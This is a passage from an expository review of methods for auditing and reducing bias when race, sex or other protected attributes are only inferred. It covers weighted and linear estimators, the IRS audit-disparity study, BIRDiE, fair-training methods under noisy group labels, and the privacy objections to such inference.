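| Prefers high incomes, favours *b* among neighbours | 18.4 | 10 | 115 |
| Ignores income, favours *a* | 6.4 | 40 | 40 |
| Prefers high incomes, favours *a* among neighbours | 17.6 | 26 | 110 |

The method fails for the lender that favours *b* among neighbours, because its covariances have opposite signs. For the other lenders, the true gap lies within the range or at one end of it, but several upper limits exceed 100 points, the largest possible gap in approval rates.

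The ranges are this wide because neighbourhood predicts group poorly. With calibrated probabilities, the ratio of the linear estimate to the weighted one is Var(*A*) / Var(*p*) for any outcome. In this town that ratio is 6.25. As a predictor improves, its probabilities move towards 0 and 1 and the two estimates converge.

In *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, Elzayn, Black and colleagues extended the result to gaps in error rates, including those used in equalized odds. For these gaps, the probabilities must be well calibrated among the people each error rate covers, such as those who would repay a loan. In tests on voter records and on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, the ranges were up to 5.5 times narrower than those from earlier methods.

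The sample has to represent the people outside it well enough to give the right signs. This is easier than getting the size of the gap right, but a survey answered mostly by successful applicants could still get the signs wrong.

### Tax audits in the United States

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not record taxpayers' race. To find out whether it audits Black taxpayers more often than others, Elzayn and colleagues, including IRS and Treasury staff, analysed about 148 million tax returns for 2014. The IRS had selected 780,627 of these for ordinary audits. The researchers used BIFSG to estimate the probability that each taxpayer was Black. For couples who filed jointly, they estimated it for the main filer.

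To check the covariances, the researchers matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina's voter register, which records self-reported race. The IRS audited Black taxpayers more often than non-Black taxpayers with the same predicted probability of being Black, and among taxpayers of the same race, it audited those with a higher predicted probability more often. Both covariances were therefore positive, and stayed positive when the researchers reweighted the sample to resemble the whole country.

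The weighted estimate of the audit rate was 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The linear estimate of the gap was 1.34 percentage points. By these estimates, the IRS was 2.9 to 4.7 times as likely to audit a Black taxpayer as a non-Black one.

Kallus and colleagues' bounds could not establish even the direction of this gap, probably because audits are rare. When the IRS audits about one return in 200, Black taxpayers could account for all or none of the audits in most neighbourhoods.

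The narrower range depends on registered voters being representative of taxpayers, and many taxpayers are not registered to vote. But voter records from six other states gave similar results, and Elzayn and colleagues cite a separate study that found the gap in a national sample of residents of certain tax-subsidised apartments.

#### Why the gap arose

Most of the gap came from people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports low- and middle-income workers. The gap was 1.96 to 2.90 points among claimants, compared with 0.10 to 0.18 points among other taxpayers. Black taxpayers accounted for 21% of EITC claims but 43% of EITC audits, according to ABC News' *IRS acts to address wide disparity in audit rates between Black taxpayers*.

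Selection for these audits was largely automated and did not use race. The IRS audited Black claimants more often than other claimants at every level of underreported tax, so differences in underreporting did not explain the gap.

To find the cause, Elzayn and colleagues used 71,878 IRS research audits of randomly selected taxpayers from between 2010 and 2014. These audits show errors on all kinds of returns, including returns that would not normally be audited. The researchers simulated different ways of choosing which EITC claimants in this group to audit, always selecting 1.45% of them, and estimated the resulting audit rates with the weighted method.

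| How returns are chosen | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Largest *predicted* total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest *predicted* overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |

Selecting tax returns for the most unpaid tax would reverse the gap in audit rates, while selecting them for overclaimed credits reproduces it. Selection based on predicted overclaims gives audit rates close to the actual ones. According to government documents, the main EITC audit programme aims to find people who do not qualify for credits. Elzayn and colleagues therefore conclude that this choice of target was an important cause of the gap. The evidence is indirect because the IRS keeps its selection formula confidential.

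The target matters because the groups tend to make different errors. About 27% of Black claimants' returns listed a child or other dependant whom the taxpayer could not claim, compared with 16% of other claimants' returns. One likely reason is that Black Americans have lower marriage rates, and an unmarried person cannot claim a partner's child even when helping to support the child. The largest amounts of unpaid tax came from people who hid so much business income that they appeared to qualify for the credit, and these people were disproportionately non-Black.

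An EITC audit cost the IRS an average of $369.70 if the return had substantial business income and $23.09 if it did not. Switching to selecting audits by total underreporting, without reducing their number, would raise the cost of examining EITC returns almost tenfold, although it would also find more unpaid tax.

#### What the IRS did

In September 2023, the IRS commissioner told Congress that internal work by the IRS and the Treasury had confirmed the study's general findings (Werfel (2023)). He said the agency would substantially reduce the number of mail audits focused on the EITC and certain other credits. It had also changed how its automated risk score used information about where children live, and was testing two other ways of selecting EITC returns.

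The Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity's *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) states that the IRS uses birth records to check whether a child is related to the claimant, and that it was more likely to lack this information for Black taxpayers. The IRS had made progress in filling the gaps and had introduced a new risk score for EITC returns.

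The IRS also attributed part of the disparity to dishonest tax preparers, but the subcommittee could not verify this. Black taxpayers made up 26% of EITC claimants who used high-risk preparers and 20% of all claimants, a much smaller difference than the one in audit rates. In September 2024, the subcommittee still could not tell whether the IRS's changes would close the gap in audit rates.

### BIRDiE

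The tax study needed some self-reported data to check its covariances. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* offers a method for auditors who have none. The method, BIRDiE (Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation), assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place and share any other recorded characteristics. Under this assumption, Black people named Smith would have the same loan approval rate as Black people named Washington in the same county.

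Unlike the weighted estimator, BIRDiE allows for a lender that treats a Black Smith and a white Smith from the same street differently.

An invented example shows how BIRDiE's assumption makes the gap calculable. Suppose that two surnames are equally common in one town. Group *a* makes up 80% of people with one surname and 30% of people with the other, and everyone else belongs to group *b*. A lender approves 70% of applicants with the first surname and 45% of those with the second. If *x* and *y* are the approval rates of groups *a* and *b*, then

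0.8*x* + 0.2*y* = 0.70

0.3*x* + 0.7*y* = 0.45

The solution is *x* = 80% and *y* = 30%, a gap of 50 points. The weighted estimator gives a gap of about 13 points from the same figures.

Real data contain thousands of surnames, which provide many more equations than unknowns. Solving the equations separately for each small area can produce impossible answers, such as an approval rate below zero. BIRDiE avoids this by fitting a statistical model that keeps every rate between 0 and 100% and can share information between areas. It alternates between updating each person's race probabilities, using the outcome as well as the name and address, and recalculating each group's outcome rates from those probabilities. The auditor can then use the final probabilities as weights.

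#### How well it works

The researchers tested BIRDiE on North Carolina voters, whose self-reported race is public. The outcome was registration as a Democrat, which was much more common among Black voters than among white voters.

| Method | Black–white gap, in points |
|---|---|
| Self-reported race | 54.6 |
| BIRDiE | 48.8 |
| Thresholded estimator | 26.5 |
| Weighted estimator | 16.8 |

BIRDiE used the same BISG probabilities as the weighted estimator, but its error was about 85% smaller. Party registration is a favourable test for BIRDiE, though, because race is strongly related to party even among people with the same surname and address, and weighting does worst under that condition. The researchers also left out the 22% of voter records that lacked race or that they could not match to another file. In an earlier version of their study of small-business loans, Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez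 also found that BIRDiE performed better than other methods.

The researchers then applied BIRDiE to about 17 million US tax returns for 2019. They wanted to know who benefits from the mortgage interest deduction, which lets homeowners subtract mortgage interest from their taxable income.

| Group | Share claiming the deduction | Average deduction among claimants |
|---|---|---|
| White | 10.6% | $13,500 |
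| Black | 6.5% | $9,700 |
| Hispanic | 4.6% | $13,000 |
| Asian | 12% | $17,300 |

Lower home ownership can account for the smaller share of Black taxpayers who claim the deduction. It does not fully explain the Hispanic figure, which is 2.5 points lower than the share with mortgages would suggest. The tax data contain no self-reported race to check these estimates against.

#### When the assumption fails

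BIRDiE's assumption fails if the surname itself affects the decision. An employer who rejects applicants with Black-sounding names treats two Black applicants differently according to their surnames. The weighted estimator can handle this case only if the attribute predictor includes everything else the employer considers.

The assumption also fails when a racial category combines groups with different surnames and different outcomes. Among Asian Americans in the same county, people named Gupta and people named Nguyen may have different average incomes, and so different approval rates.

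An auditor can test for this problem by grouping surnames by likely origin and adding the origin to the model as another characteristic. When the researchers did this for the North Carolina voters with nine surname groups, the estimated registration rates changed by 1 point on average and by at most 3.6 points. A small change is reassuring, but the test cannot detect differences between surnames of the same origin.

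BIRDiE also inherits errors in the BISG probabilities, including those for women who take the surname of a husband of another race.

### When the auditor sees only totals

An outside auditor of an advertising platform can choose who is eligible to see an ad, but the platform reports only totals for groups of viewers, so the auditor cannot link a person's inferred race to whether that person saw the ad. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2025) found in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* that errors in inferred attributes can cause this kind of audit to miss real skew in ad delivery.

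Suppose an auditor uploads two equally long lists, one of people labelled Black and one of people labelled white, and 80% of the labels on each list are right. The auditor then runs ads for two similar jobs. Black people make up 56% of the viewers of one ad and 50% of the viewers of the other, a skew of 6 points.

If the labelling errors are unrelated to who sees the ads, people from the Black list make up 53.6% of the first ad's viewers (0.8 × 56% + 0.2 × 44%) and 50% of the second's. The skew appears to be 3.6 points. With 1,000 viewers for each ad, a difference of 6 points would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level but 3.6 points would not, so the auditor would probably report that the test found no skew.

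Imana and colleagues propose adjusting for the expected inference error. The simplest adjustment is to divide the measured skew by 0.6, the sum of the two lists' purities minus 1, which recovers the 6 points. But the division also magnifies the random error, so the auditor would need about 2.8 times as many viewers to measure the skew as precisely as with correct labels.

The auditor could also limit the lists to people with very high predicted probabilities. This makes the labels more accurate, but for race it selects people from highly segregated areas, whom the platform may treat differently from other members of their group.

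### Choosing a method

The right method depends first on what data the auditor has.

| Data available | Method | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions and proxies, with the attribute only in a separate dataset | Data-combination bounds | People with the same proxies have the same group mix in both datasets |
| The above, with proxies that cover everything the decision-maker used | Weighted estimator | The predictor is well calibrated for these proxies |
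| Decisions, surnames and addresses | BIRDiE | Surname is unrelated to the decision among people of the same race and place |
| Inferred attributes for everyone and self-reported ones for some | Weighted and linear estimates as limits | The covariances have the same sign in the full population |
| Self-reported attributes for a large random sample | Direct comparison | Few people decline to answer |
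| Totals for labelled groups | Adjustment for labelling errors | The errors are unrelated to the outcome, and the auditor knows how common they are |

The car-loan company has decisions, surnames and addresses. It can calculate the data-combination bounds first, since they require the weakest assumption. If the bounds exclude zero, they establish the direction of the gap. If they include zero, as they did for mortgages, the company needs to consider how it makes decisions. BIRDiE is a reasonable choice if an automated model approves the loans without using names, but it is riskier if loan officers see the names, because the officers may react to them.

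In that case, the company could use the self-test exception to ask some applicants for their race, then check whether the weighted and linear estimates bracket the true gap. It should try to get answers from both refused and approved applicants, because a sample with few refused applicants could give the wrong signs.

The company should choose its method and state its assumptions before it sees any results, because otherwise it could report whichever number suits it. On the same North Carolina voters, the weighted estimator gave a gap of 16.8 points and BIRDiE gave a gap of 48.8 points.

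## Can a model be made fairer when the attribute is only guessed?

Developers can use inferred attributes to make a model fairer, but the true gap usually shrinks less than the measured one, and in bad cases it grows. An audit leaves the model's decisions unchanged, so mislabelling an applicant distorts only the measured gap. Training a model to close that gap changes its decisions, possibly in ways that depend on the attribute predictor's mistakes.

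Some methods, such as FairGNN, use the inferred attribute only in training, and the finished model makes decisions without using a person's group. Others use the attribute for each decision, so the rule applied to an applicant depends on their predicted group. Mislabelled applicants then get the rule meant for the other group. The law also limits the use of race in individual decisions.

### What a limit on the measured gap guarantees

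Suppose a developer allows a gap of at most 3 points between the approval rates of two inferred groups. If the predictor's mistakes are unrelated to the decisions, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by the sum of the two purities minus 1. The limit therefore guarantees that

true gap ≤ tolerance / (*π*_a + *π*_b − 1)

If both predicted groups are 80% pure, a tolerance of 3 points allows a true gap of 3 / 0.6 = 5 points.

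How the mistakes are split between the groups also matters. If the predictor mislabels 20 people in each of two groups of 100, both purities are 80%. If it instead mislabels 40 people in group *a* and none in group *b*, the purities are 100% and 71%, and the same tolerance allows only 4.2 points. Bharti and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues that, for a fixed number of mistakes, the best predictor for this purpose has the most unequal error rates.

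All this assumes that, within each true group, correctly and incorrectly labeled people have the same approval rate. Training can make these rates differ. In this invented example, each group has 100 people, the predictor mislabels 20 people in each, and the cells show how many people each model approves.

| Model | *a*, labelled *a* (80) | *b*, labelled *a* (20) | *a*, labelled *b* (20) | *b*, labelled *b* (80) | Measured gap | True gap |
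|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48 | 8 | 12 | 32 | 12 | 20 |
| Equal rates for everyone | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Random changes by label | 43 | 7 | 13 | 37 | 0 | 12 |
| Cheapest changes | 48 | 2 | 18 | 32 | 0 | 32 |

All three new models close the measured gap, but only the first closes the true gap. In the next row, the developer randomly overturns some approvals of people labelled *a* and some refusals of people labelled *b*. Members of *a* who are mislabelled as *b* benefit along with group *b*, and more than half of the true gap remains.

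The last row shows what can happen when training favours the changes that reduce accuracy least. If the predictor relies on addresses, the members of *a* whom it labels *b* live in mostly *b* areas but may have strong applications, so approving more of them reduces accuracy least. Refusing more members of *b* labelled *a* may likewise reduce accuracy least. The true gap grows from 20 points to 32. Greenwald and colleagues suspected that some lenders exploit BISG in this way on purpose, but a training algorithm can do it without anyone intending it. The model does not need the inferred label as an input, as long as its other inputs help to predict the labelling mistakes.

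### Adjusting the decisions of a finished model

The simplest methods change some of the trained model's decisions without changing the model itself. Hardt and colleagues introduced a standard procedure for equalized odds in 2016. It sorts people by group and by the model's initial decision, then gives each of the four combinations its own probability of final approval. For example, the developer might uphold 95% of the approvals in one group and overturn 10% of the refusals in the other. A linear program finds the four probabilities that satisfy equalized odds with the fewest errors. Because the changes are random, two people with identical files can get different decisions.

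Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, studied a developer who has only a noisy attribute when choosing the four probabilities but knows the true attribute when applying them. An employer might be in this position if new applicants state their sex but the old records do not include it. The procedure then never widens the gap in true-positive or false-positive rates, provided that two conditions hold:

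- Among people with the same true attribute and outcome, the model's initial decision is unrelated to whether the label is wrong.
- For each outcome, the two groups' mislabelling rates add up to no more than 100%, and neither rate reaches 100%.

The second condition is easy to meet, but address-based predictors often violate the first. Awasthi and colleagues also give examples in which violating either condition makes the model less fair.

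The original model in the table shows why the guarantee is plausible. Suppose all 200 people would repay, so the approval rates are true-positive rates. The developer measures a gap of 12 points and picks probabilities that would bring both inferred groups to 50%. Applied to the true groups, the same probabilities lower group *a*'s rate from 60% to about 54% and raise group *b*'s from 40% to about 46%. The correction is too weak because mislabelling hides part of the gap, but it still cuts the true gap from 20 points to 7.

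Awasthi and colleagues tested the procedure on a drug-use survey of 1,885 people. They guessed each person's gender from two personality scores, and the guess was wrong 40% of the time. A separate model predicted whether the person had used a given drug in the past decade. The figures are averages over 200 runs, and the gaps are in percentage points.

| Drug | True-positive gap | False-positive gap | Errors, original model | Errors, guessed gender | Errors, true gender |
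|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amphetamines | 8.5 → 7.6 | 10.6 → 6.5 | 31.7% | 33.9% | 35.2% |
| Benzodiazepines | 7.4 → 6.4 | 13.2 → 10.0 | 35.1% | 36.9% | 39.0% |
| Cannabis | 9.2 → 9.1 | 5.2 → 7.3 | 21.4% | 22.7% | 25.5% |

Even very poor guesses usually helped a little. The false-positive gap for cannabis grew, but it also grew when the researchers used people's true gender, which they attribute to the small samples. In another test, they mislabelled only people for whom the model's prediction was already wrong, which breaks the first condition. The gap on a census dataset about income then grew sharply, even at a moderate rate of mislabelling.

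#### Limiting the worst case

The car-loan company cannot use this version, because it does not know applicants' race when it decides either. Bharti and colleagues use the inferred attribute in both steps. They cannot guarantee that the true gap will shrink, so they minimise the largest gap consistent with the data.

The developer needs to know how many people in each predicted group have the wrong label, but not which ones. Each predicted group has 100 people, 20 of them with the wrong label, and the last three models in the table each approve 50 people per group. In the worst case for group *b*, the lender approved all 20 mislabelled members of *a* and refused all 20 mislabelled members of *b*. Group *a* then has 70 approvals and group *b* has 30. This worst-case gap of 40 points is the same for all three models, so the developer cannot tell them apart.

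When the mistakes are equally common in both directions, the bound is

worst-case gap = |measured gap| + *u* (1/*r*_a + 1/*r*_b)

Here *u* is the share of all people who are mislabelled in each direction. *r*_a and *r*_b are the shares of all people who have each predicted label and the outcome in question, such as repaying. In the example, this gives 0 + 0.1 × (2 + 2) = 0.4. The developer usually does not know how many of the mislabelled people would repay, so the bound assumes that all of them would.

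The formula also requires that each combination of predicted group and outcome contain at least as many approvals as mislabelled people, and at least as many refusals. A developer can check this condition from the available data. It failed for false-positive rates in a test on Californian census data, where the model predicted who had public health insurance and produced very few false positives.

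If mistakes are more common in one direction, equalising the measured rates is no longer the safest policy. Suppose all 100 people labelled *a* belong there, but 20 of the 100 labelled *b* really belong to *a*. Approving 70 people in each predicted group allows a true gap of up to 29 points against group *a*. Approving 80 of those labelled *a* and 70 of those labelled *b* limits the gap to 21 points in either direction. (The linear program in the paper reverses two signs in the condition for this optimum, but the theorem it comes from has them right.)

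Bharti and colleagues tried the correction on a model that detects abnormalities in chest X-rays. A second model guessed patients' sex from the images and was wrong for 2.3% of them. The correction lowered the worst-case gap in true-positive rates from about 10 points to about 6, with slightly more errors. Simply equalising the rates of the inferred groups produced a smaller true gap, but a developer without the true attribute could not have known that. The bound was useful here because the sex predictor was so accurate. At the error rates typical of BISG, it would often be too wide to be useful.

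### Building a predictor for fair training

Training against inferred groups fails when the predictor's mistakes make the resulting model look fairer than it is. In *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness*, Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021) search for such models in advance and correct the predictor. In their setting, one organisation has people's true attributes and builds the predictor, and another uses it to train a fair model.

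The predictor must give the right totals, but it does not have to identify individuals well. For demographic parity, whichever model the second organisation chooses, the predicted probabilities of group membership for the people that model approves must add up to the number of group members among them. For equal error rates, the same must hold for the people the model misclassifies. This property is called multiaccuracy.

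In the lending town, probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 meet the requirement for any model that uses only the neighbourhood. If a lender approves everyone in the high-income neighbourhood, it approves 70 members of group *a*, which equals the sum of 100 probabilities of 0.7. The same probabilities don't meet the requirement for a model that also uses income within a neighbourhood, if income there differs between the groups.

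A predictor that gave the exact probability of membership for every combination of the model's inputs would always satisfy the condition for demographic parity. For error rates, the attribute would also have to be unrelated to the outcome among people with the same inputs. In practice the first organisation has only a sample, so the algorithm alternates between searching for the model whose total is most wrong and adjusting the predictor to reduce that error. If the predictor estimates each group's error rate to within 1 percentage point for every possible model, the gap between the true groups can exceed a limit set on the inferred groups by at most 2 points.

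Diana and colleagues tested this on census survey data from New York, using six prediction tasks and three attributes: race (white or not), sex, and age (above or below 40). They aimed for equal error rates across groups. In predicting whether someone earned more than $50,000, models trained with inferred race had a gap between groups about 0.3 points larger than models trained with true race, and an overall error rate about 1 point higher. For age, the results were nearly identical. For sex, the smallest gap reached with inferred sex was about 0.7 points larger than with true sex. Assigning each person a single label generally worked worse than using probabilities, even those from a plain linear regression.

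On some other tasks the predictor failed, and the resulting models broke the limit. The first organisation could have detected all of these failures while building the predictor, because it had the true attributes. The second organisation has no such check, so if its applicants differ from the people in the original data, the guarantee no longer applies and its own records will not show the problem. For example, a mortgage lender could build a predictor from its applicants' self-reported race and credit histories, but a car lender that used it would be applying it to a different population. Diana and colleagues call such predictors a second-best solution, for use only when an organisation cannot collect the attribute.

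### Training with a margin for mistakes

Developers can also require a model to be fair under every plausible pattern of labelling mistakes. *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) derives a limit on how unfair a model can be to the true groups when it treats the groups as labelled fairly, and introduces two training methods that guarantee fairness for the true groups. Broadly, the methods find the pattern of mistakes that would make the current model most unfair, change the model to meet the fairness requirement under that pattern, and repeat. In two case studies, they protected the true groups better than training that ignored the mistakes.

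The danger is that the model has to be fair even under patterns of labeling errors that never occur. Suppose the developer in the table knows only that 20 people in each predicted group have the wrong label. To keep the worst-case gap below 5 points, the model would have to approve almost nobody or almost everybody. The developer needs more information to rule out some of these patterns.

Elzayn and colleagues get that information from a small sample of self-reported attributes. By the bracketing result, the linear estimate is an upper limit on the true gap if two covariances are positive. A developer can enforce this condition during training, whereas an auditor has to check whether a finished model meets it. The training method requires the linear estimate, calculated from everyone's inferred attributes, to stay below the tolerance, and both covariances to be zero or positive in the self-reported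 sample.

The algorithm attaches a penalty to each requirement and raises it whenever the model breaks that requirement. It also trains a second model with all the signs reversed, to allow for a gap in the other direction, and keeps the more accurate of the two.

In the main test, the model predicted whether Florida voters would turn out in the 2016 election. The data covered 150,000 voters, only 1,500 of whom had self-reported race available to the method. Elzayn and colleagues set limits of 4, 6, 8 and 10 points on the racial gaps in positive predictions, true-positive rates and false-positive rates. Averaged over ten runs, their method met all 12 limits on voters outside the training data. Training on the 1,500 voters alone met none. Wang and colleagues' method met one of the eight limits it was tested on, as the available version could not limit the gap in positive predictions. The new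 method was usually about as accurate as the others. It was less accurate when the limit applied to false-positive rates, where it also reduced the gap by far the most.

This is strong evidence for one prediction task in one state, where names and addresses predict race fairly well. With a weak predictor, the linear estimate can be far above the true gap, and training then gives up accuracy to make the true gap smaller than required. If a lender in the example town considers only income, the linear estimate is 6.25 times the true gap, so limiting the estimate to 5 points would force the true gap down to 0.8 points.

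### How accurate do the guesses have to be?

*Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty* (2025) recommends using an inferred attribute to make a model fairer only if the predictor is at least 75% accurate, but the evidence for that threshold is weaker than it sounds.

The researchers tested six common methods. Three alter the training data, two alter the training process, and one sets a different approval cut-off for each group. They measured fairness as the ratio of the two groups' rates of favourable predictions, where 1 means equal rates and 0.8 is a common minimum. In two datasets, one on reoffending and one on credit-card default, they flipped the true attribute for a growing share of people. With 75% of the attribute labels correct, all six methods gave fairer results than no correction.

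They chose 75% because many machine-learning models are 70% to 90% accurate, and did not estimate the accuracy at which correction starts to help. The results on their third dataset suggest that it is below 75%. The dataset contained the Twitter posts of 736 politicians, and the task was to predict each politician's party. Three existing tools guessed gender from the posts with 72% to 77% accuracy (averaged over men and women). Even with the least accurate tool, every method raised the fairness ratio from 0.52 to at least 0.67.

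No method reached 0.8 with guessed gender, however. The ratios were between 0.67 and 0.73, compared with 0.84 to 0.94 with true gender. Group-specific cut-offs gave the best result with true gender, but their ratio fell the most with guessed gender.

For predictors that are only about 75% accurate, the researchers recommend the disparate impact remover, which adjusts the input data so that the two groups have similar distributions. It lost the least when guesses replaced the true attribute, partly because it had gained less to begin with. On the politicians' data, it was among the weakest methods with all three tools, while exponentiated gradient reduction was always the best. The test set had only about 147 politicians, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

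A more serious problem is that the simulated mistakes were random within each group. The researchers varied which group had more mistakes, which made little difference, but they never linked the mistakes to income, address or the outcome, as BISG's mistakes are. Predictors with the same overall accuracy can produce any of the results in the table of 200 applicants, from closing the gap completely to widening it by more than half. A developer therefore can't judge from a single accuracy figure whether correction is safe.

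### Methods that infer no attribute

Other methods avoid guessing anyone's group and try to protect whichever people the model serves worst. One is distributionally robust optimisation, which Hashimoto and colleagues applied to fairness in 2018. As Awasthi and colleagues describe it, training minimises the error rate on the worst population that is not too different from the real one. A simplified version reduces the average error of the 20% of individuals with the largest errors. If every group of concern makes up at least 20% of the population, no group can have a higher average error than those individuals, so reducing their error lowers the highest average error any group could have.

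Hashimoto and colleagues studied services that people abandon when they work badly for them. A group that experiences many errors shrinks, which leaves the model with less data about the group and leads to more errors. Their method can interrupt this cycle. In a simulation by Awasthi and colleagues, adjusting decisions with a very noisy attribute also interrupted it.

The 20% of people with the largest errors may have little in common except bad luck or wrongly recorded outcomes. Adversarially reweighted learning, which Lahoti and colleagues introduced in 2020, looks for people who have more in common. A second model searches for combinations of features and outcomes where the first model makes many errors, and gives people with those combinations more weight in training. The method relies on the sensitive attribute being correlated with the other features. Diana and colleagues say it generally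 reduces accuracy, because it has to protect an enormous number of possible groups.

Either method can protect the wrong group. Suppose a lender's model makes the following errors and serves the self-employed worst.

| | Group *a* | Group *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | 12 errors among 40 people | 6 errors among 20 people |
| Employees | 6 errors among 60 people | 16 errors among 80 people |
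| Total error rate | 18% | 22% |

If training halves the errors for the self-employed and changes nothing else, the error rates fall to 12% and 19%. Both groups are better off, but the gap has grown from 4 points to 7 because more members of group *a* are self-employed. These methods target errors, so they also may not reduce a gap in approval rates. If the recorded outcomes are biased, a model that reproduces them perfectly will appear to serve everyone well.

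Lin and Booth (2026), in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, sort people into hidden groups by clustering the data, without any examples of the true attribute. They then remove the part of each input that the clusters explain and limit how far the predictions depend on the clusters. They report large reductions in disparity on benchmark datasets with modest losses of accuracy. But clusters in loan data could reflect age or occupation as easily as race. When the outcome is yes or no, the method can also choose the clustering whose groups differ least, which may be the one least related to any real disadvantage.

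#### Removing whatever a profile reveals

Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, use people's descriptions of themselves in place of labels. Their task was to predict whether other users of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, would find an answer helpful. The method has four steps:

1. A language model turns each answer into a vector *x* and its writer's profile text into a vector *h*.
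2. The method calculates the covariance between the two sets of vectors and finds the 50 directions in *x* that vary most strongly with the profiles.
3. It removes those directions. If the columns of *U* are the 50 directions, the new vector is *x* − *UU*ᵀ*x*.
4. A simple classifier learns to predict helpfulness from what remains.

A profile may mention a city, a job and a native language, so one removal can reduce several kinds of bias at once. Shao and colleagues compared this method with a similar one that uses labels for the attribute. Here are some of the gaps in true-positive rates, in percentage points, averaged over three language models.

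| Attribute and site | No correction | Using labels | Using profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country, Stack Overflow | 11.5 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| Country, English | 10.1 | 9.8 | 9.4 |
| Gender, Super User | 11.6 | 11.6 | 10.4 |
| Gender, Stack Overflow | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

Profiles often worked at least as well as labels, while removing 50 random directions had little effect. Part of the profiles' advantage may come from removing more directions than the label-based method did. Using profiles for country on Stack Overflow lowered accuracy from 67.4% to 65.1%. Some of the information in the profiles, such as professional experience, may be relevant to whether an answer is good.

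The gender results are less informative because the researchers inferred gender from display names, using lists of baby names from England and Wales, so even their evaluation relied on guesses. The model in these tests was also only 54% to 59% accurate, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The study did not test race or religion, and a loan application has no profile text that would reveal them.

The researchers could produce the table only because they had some label for each attribute. Without labels, a company could not tell the success on Stack Overflow from the near-failure on the English site. A method that avoids inference during training therefore still needs group data to check its results, as does every method that relies on inferred attributes. A company that wants to confirm an improvement has to ask some people for their attribute and keep their answers out of training. To measure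 a gap in approval rates to within 3 percentage points, it would need answers from roughly 2,100 people in each group.

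## What is the privacy objection to inferring what people withheld?

A person who leaves a question about race or religion blank has usually decided not to answer it. An auditor who uses an attribute predictor guesses the answer anyway, often without telling the person. Critics object that inference overrides the person's choice, can harm people whether the guess is right or wrong, creates records that others can reuse, and lets data from people who disclose an attribute reveal it for people who don't. A safeguard against one of these problems may not address the others.

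### Overriding a choice

In *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, Rumbold and Wilson (2018) argue that people keep their right to privacy over anything they did not know others could infer and would not have wanted to make public, because nobody can give up this right unintentionally. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson had argued in 1975 that people who leave private things in view give up their right to privacy over them, even if they do so by accident. Her reasoning also seems to cover whatever others can work out from what they see.

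The main example is Samaritans Radar, a web app that a British and Irish suicide-prevention charity launched in 2014. It scanned the public tweets of people a user followed and alerted the user to signs of distress. Nobody told the people who wrote the tweets. The charity maintained that "user privacy is not an issue" because the tweets were public, but following protests, it permanently withdrew the app nine days after launch.

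*A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2019) describes the privacy loss as a loss of control over how others see us. People cannot manage that impression without knowing which facts a company will draw conclusions from. *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy* (Solow-Niederman, 2022) adds that seemingly irrelevant data can be revealing, so people cannot tell what to withhold.

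This objection applies most directly to people who declined to answer. The car-loan company never asked its applicants about race, so estimating it doesn't override a refusal, but the applicants also never had a chance to refuse. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) suggest in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* that asking people directly may carry the least privacy risk, because they then know about the data and have more control over it.

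### Exposed or misdescribed

Correctly guessing an attribute that someone withheld can expose them to discrimination or violence. Andrus and Villeneuve point out that assigning someone an identity that is not theirs can cause distress as well as unfair treatment, and that automated gender recognition regularly miscategorizes transgender and nonbinary people.

A more accurate predictor misdescribes fewer people but exposes more of them, so no level of accuracy removes both harms. Suppose 1,000 users of a platform withheld their religion and the platform guesses it for all of them. At 70% accuracy, it exposes 700 people and misdescribes 300. At 90%, it exposes 900 and misdescribes 100. These harms are more serious for some people than for others, since a correct guess that someone belongs to the majority religion may do little damage.

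### Records that outlast their purpose

An audit needs inferred attributes for a few calculations, but a file that links customers to their probable religion can remain for years. Wachter and Mittelstadt warn that such profiles can move from one system to another and affect how others later treat the people they describe.

Andrus and Villeneuve give examples of organisations reusing data in this way. In 2019 the US government developed a tool called PATTERN, trained on demographic data and criminal histories, to estimate prisoners' risk of reoffending and guide their rehabilitation. The following March, the Bureau of Prisons was told to use it to decide which prisoners to move to home confinement during the COVID-19 pandemic. In another case, US immigration authorities bought mobile phone location data and used it to model the movements of undocumented immigrants.

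Although neither case involved attributes inferred for a fairness audit, both show that a dataset's original purpose is weak protection once another organisation wants it, and that a company may be unable to refuse an official demand. *Inference, Abuse, and the Limits of Privacy Law* adds that inference can harm people who have disclosed nothing new. A stalker may not need a victim's current address if a system can infer enough about her from other data.

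### When other people's disclosures are enough

Attribute predictors learn from people whose attribute is known. On the social network Pokec, FairGNN needed the regions of only 200 users to make estimates for everyone else. Solon Barocas and Karen Levy call such links between people privacy dependencies. Some come from friendship or family, but a Jotwell review of their work explains that similarity is enough. If an insurer regards Alice and Bob as alike, what Alice discloses may affect how it treats Bob, even if they have never met.

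Individual consent cannot solve this problem. Alice can consent only for herself, but a predictor trained on her data can also infer what Bob withheld. Bob cannot prevent this by keeping his record out of the training data, because the predictor barely changes without it. Andrus and Villeneuve criticise privacy laws for focusing on each person's control over their own data and ignoring how one person's data can reveal information about another.

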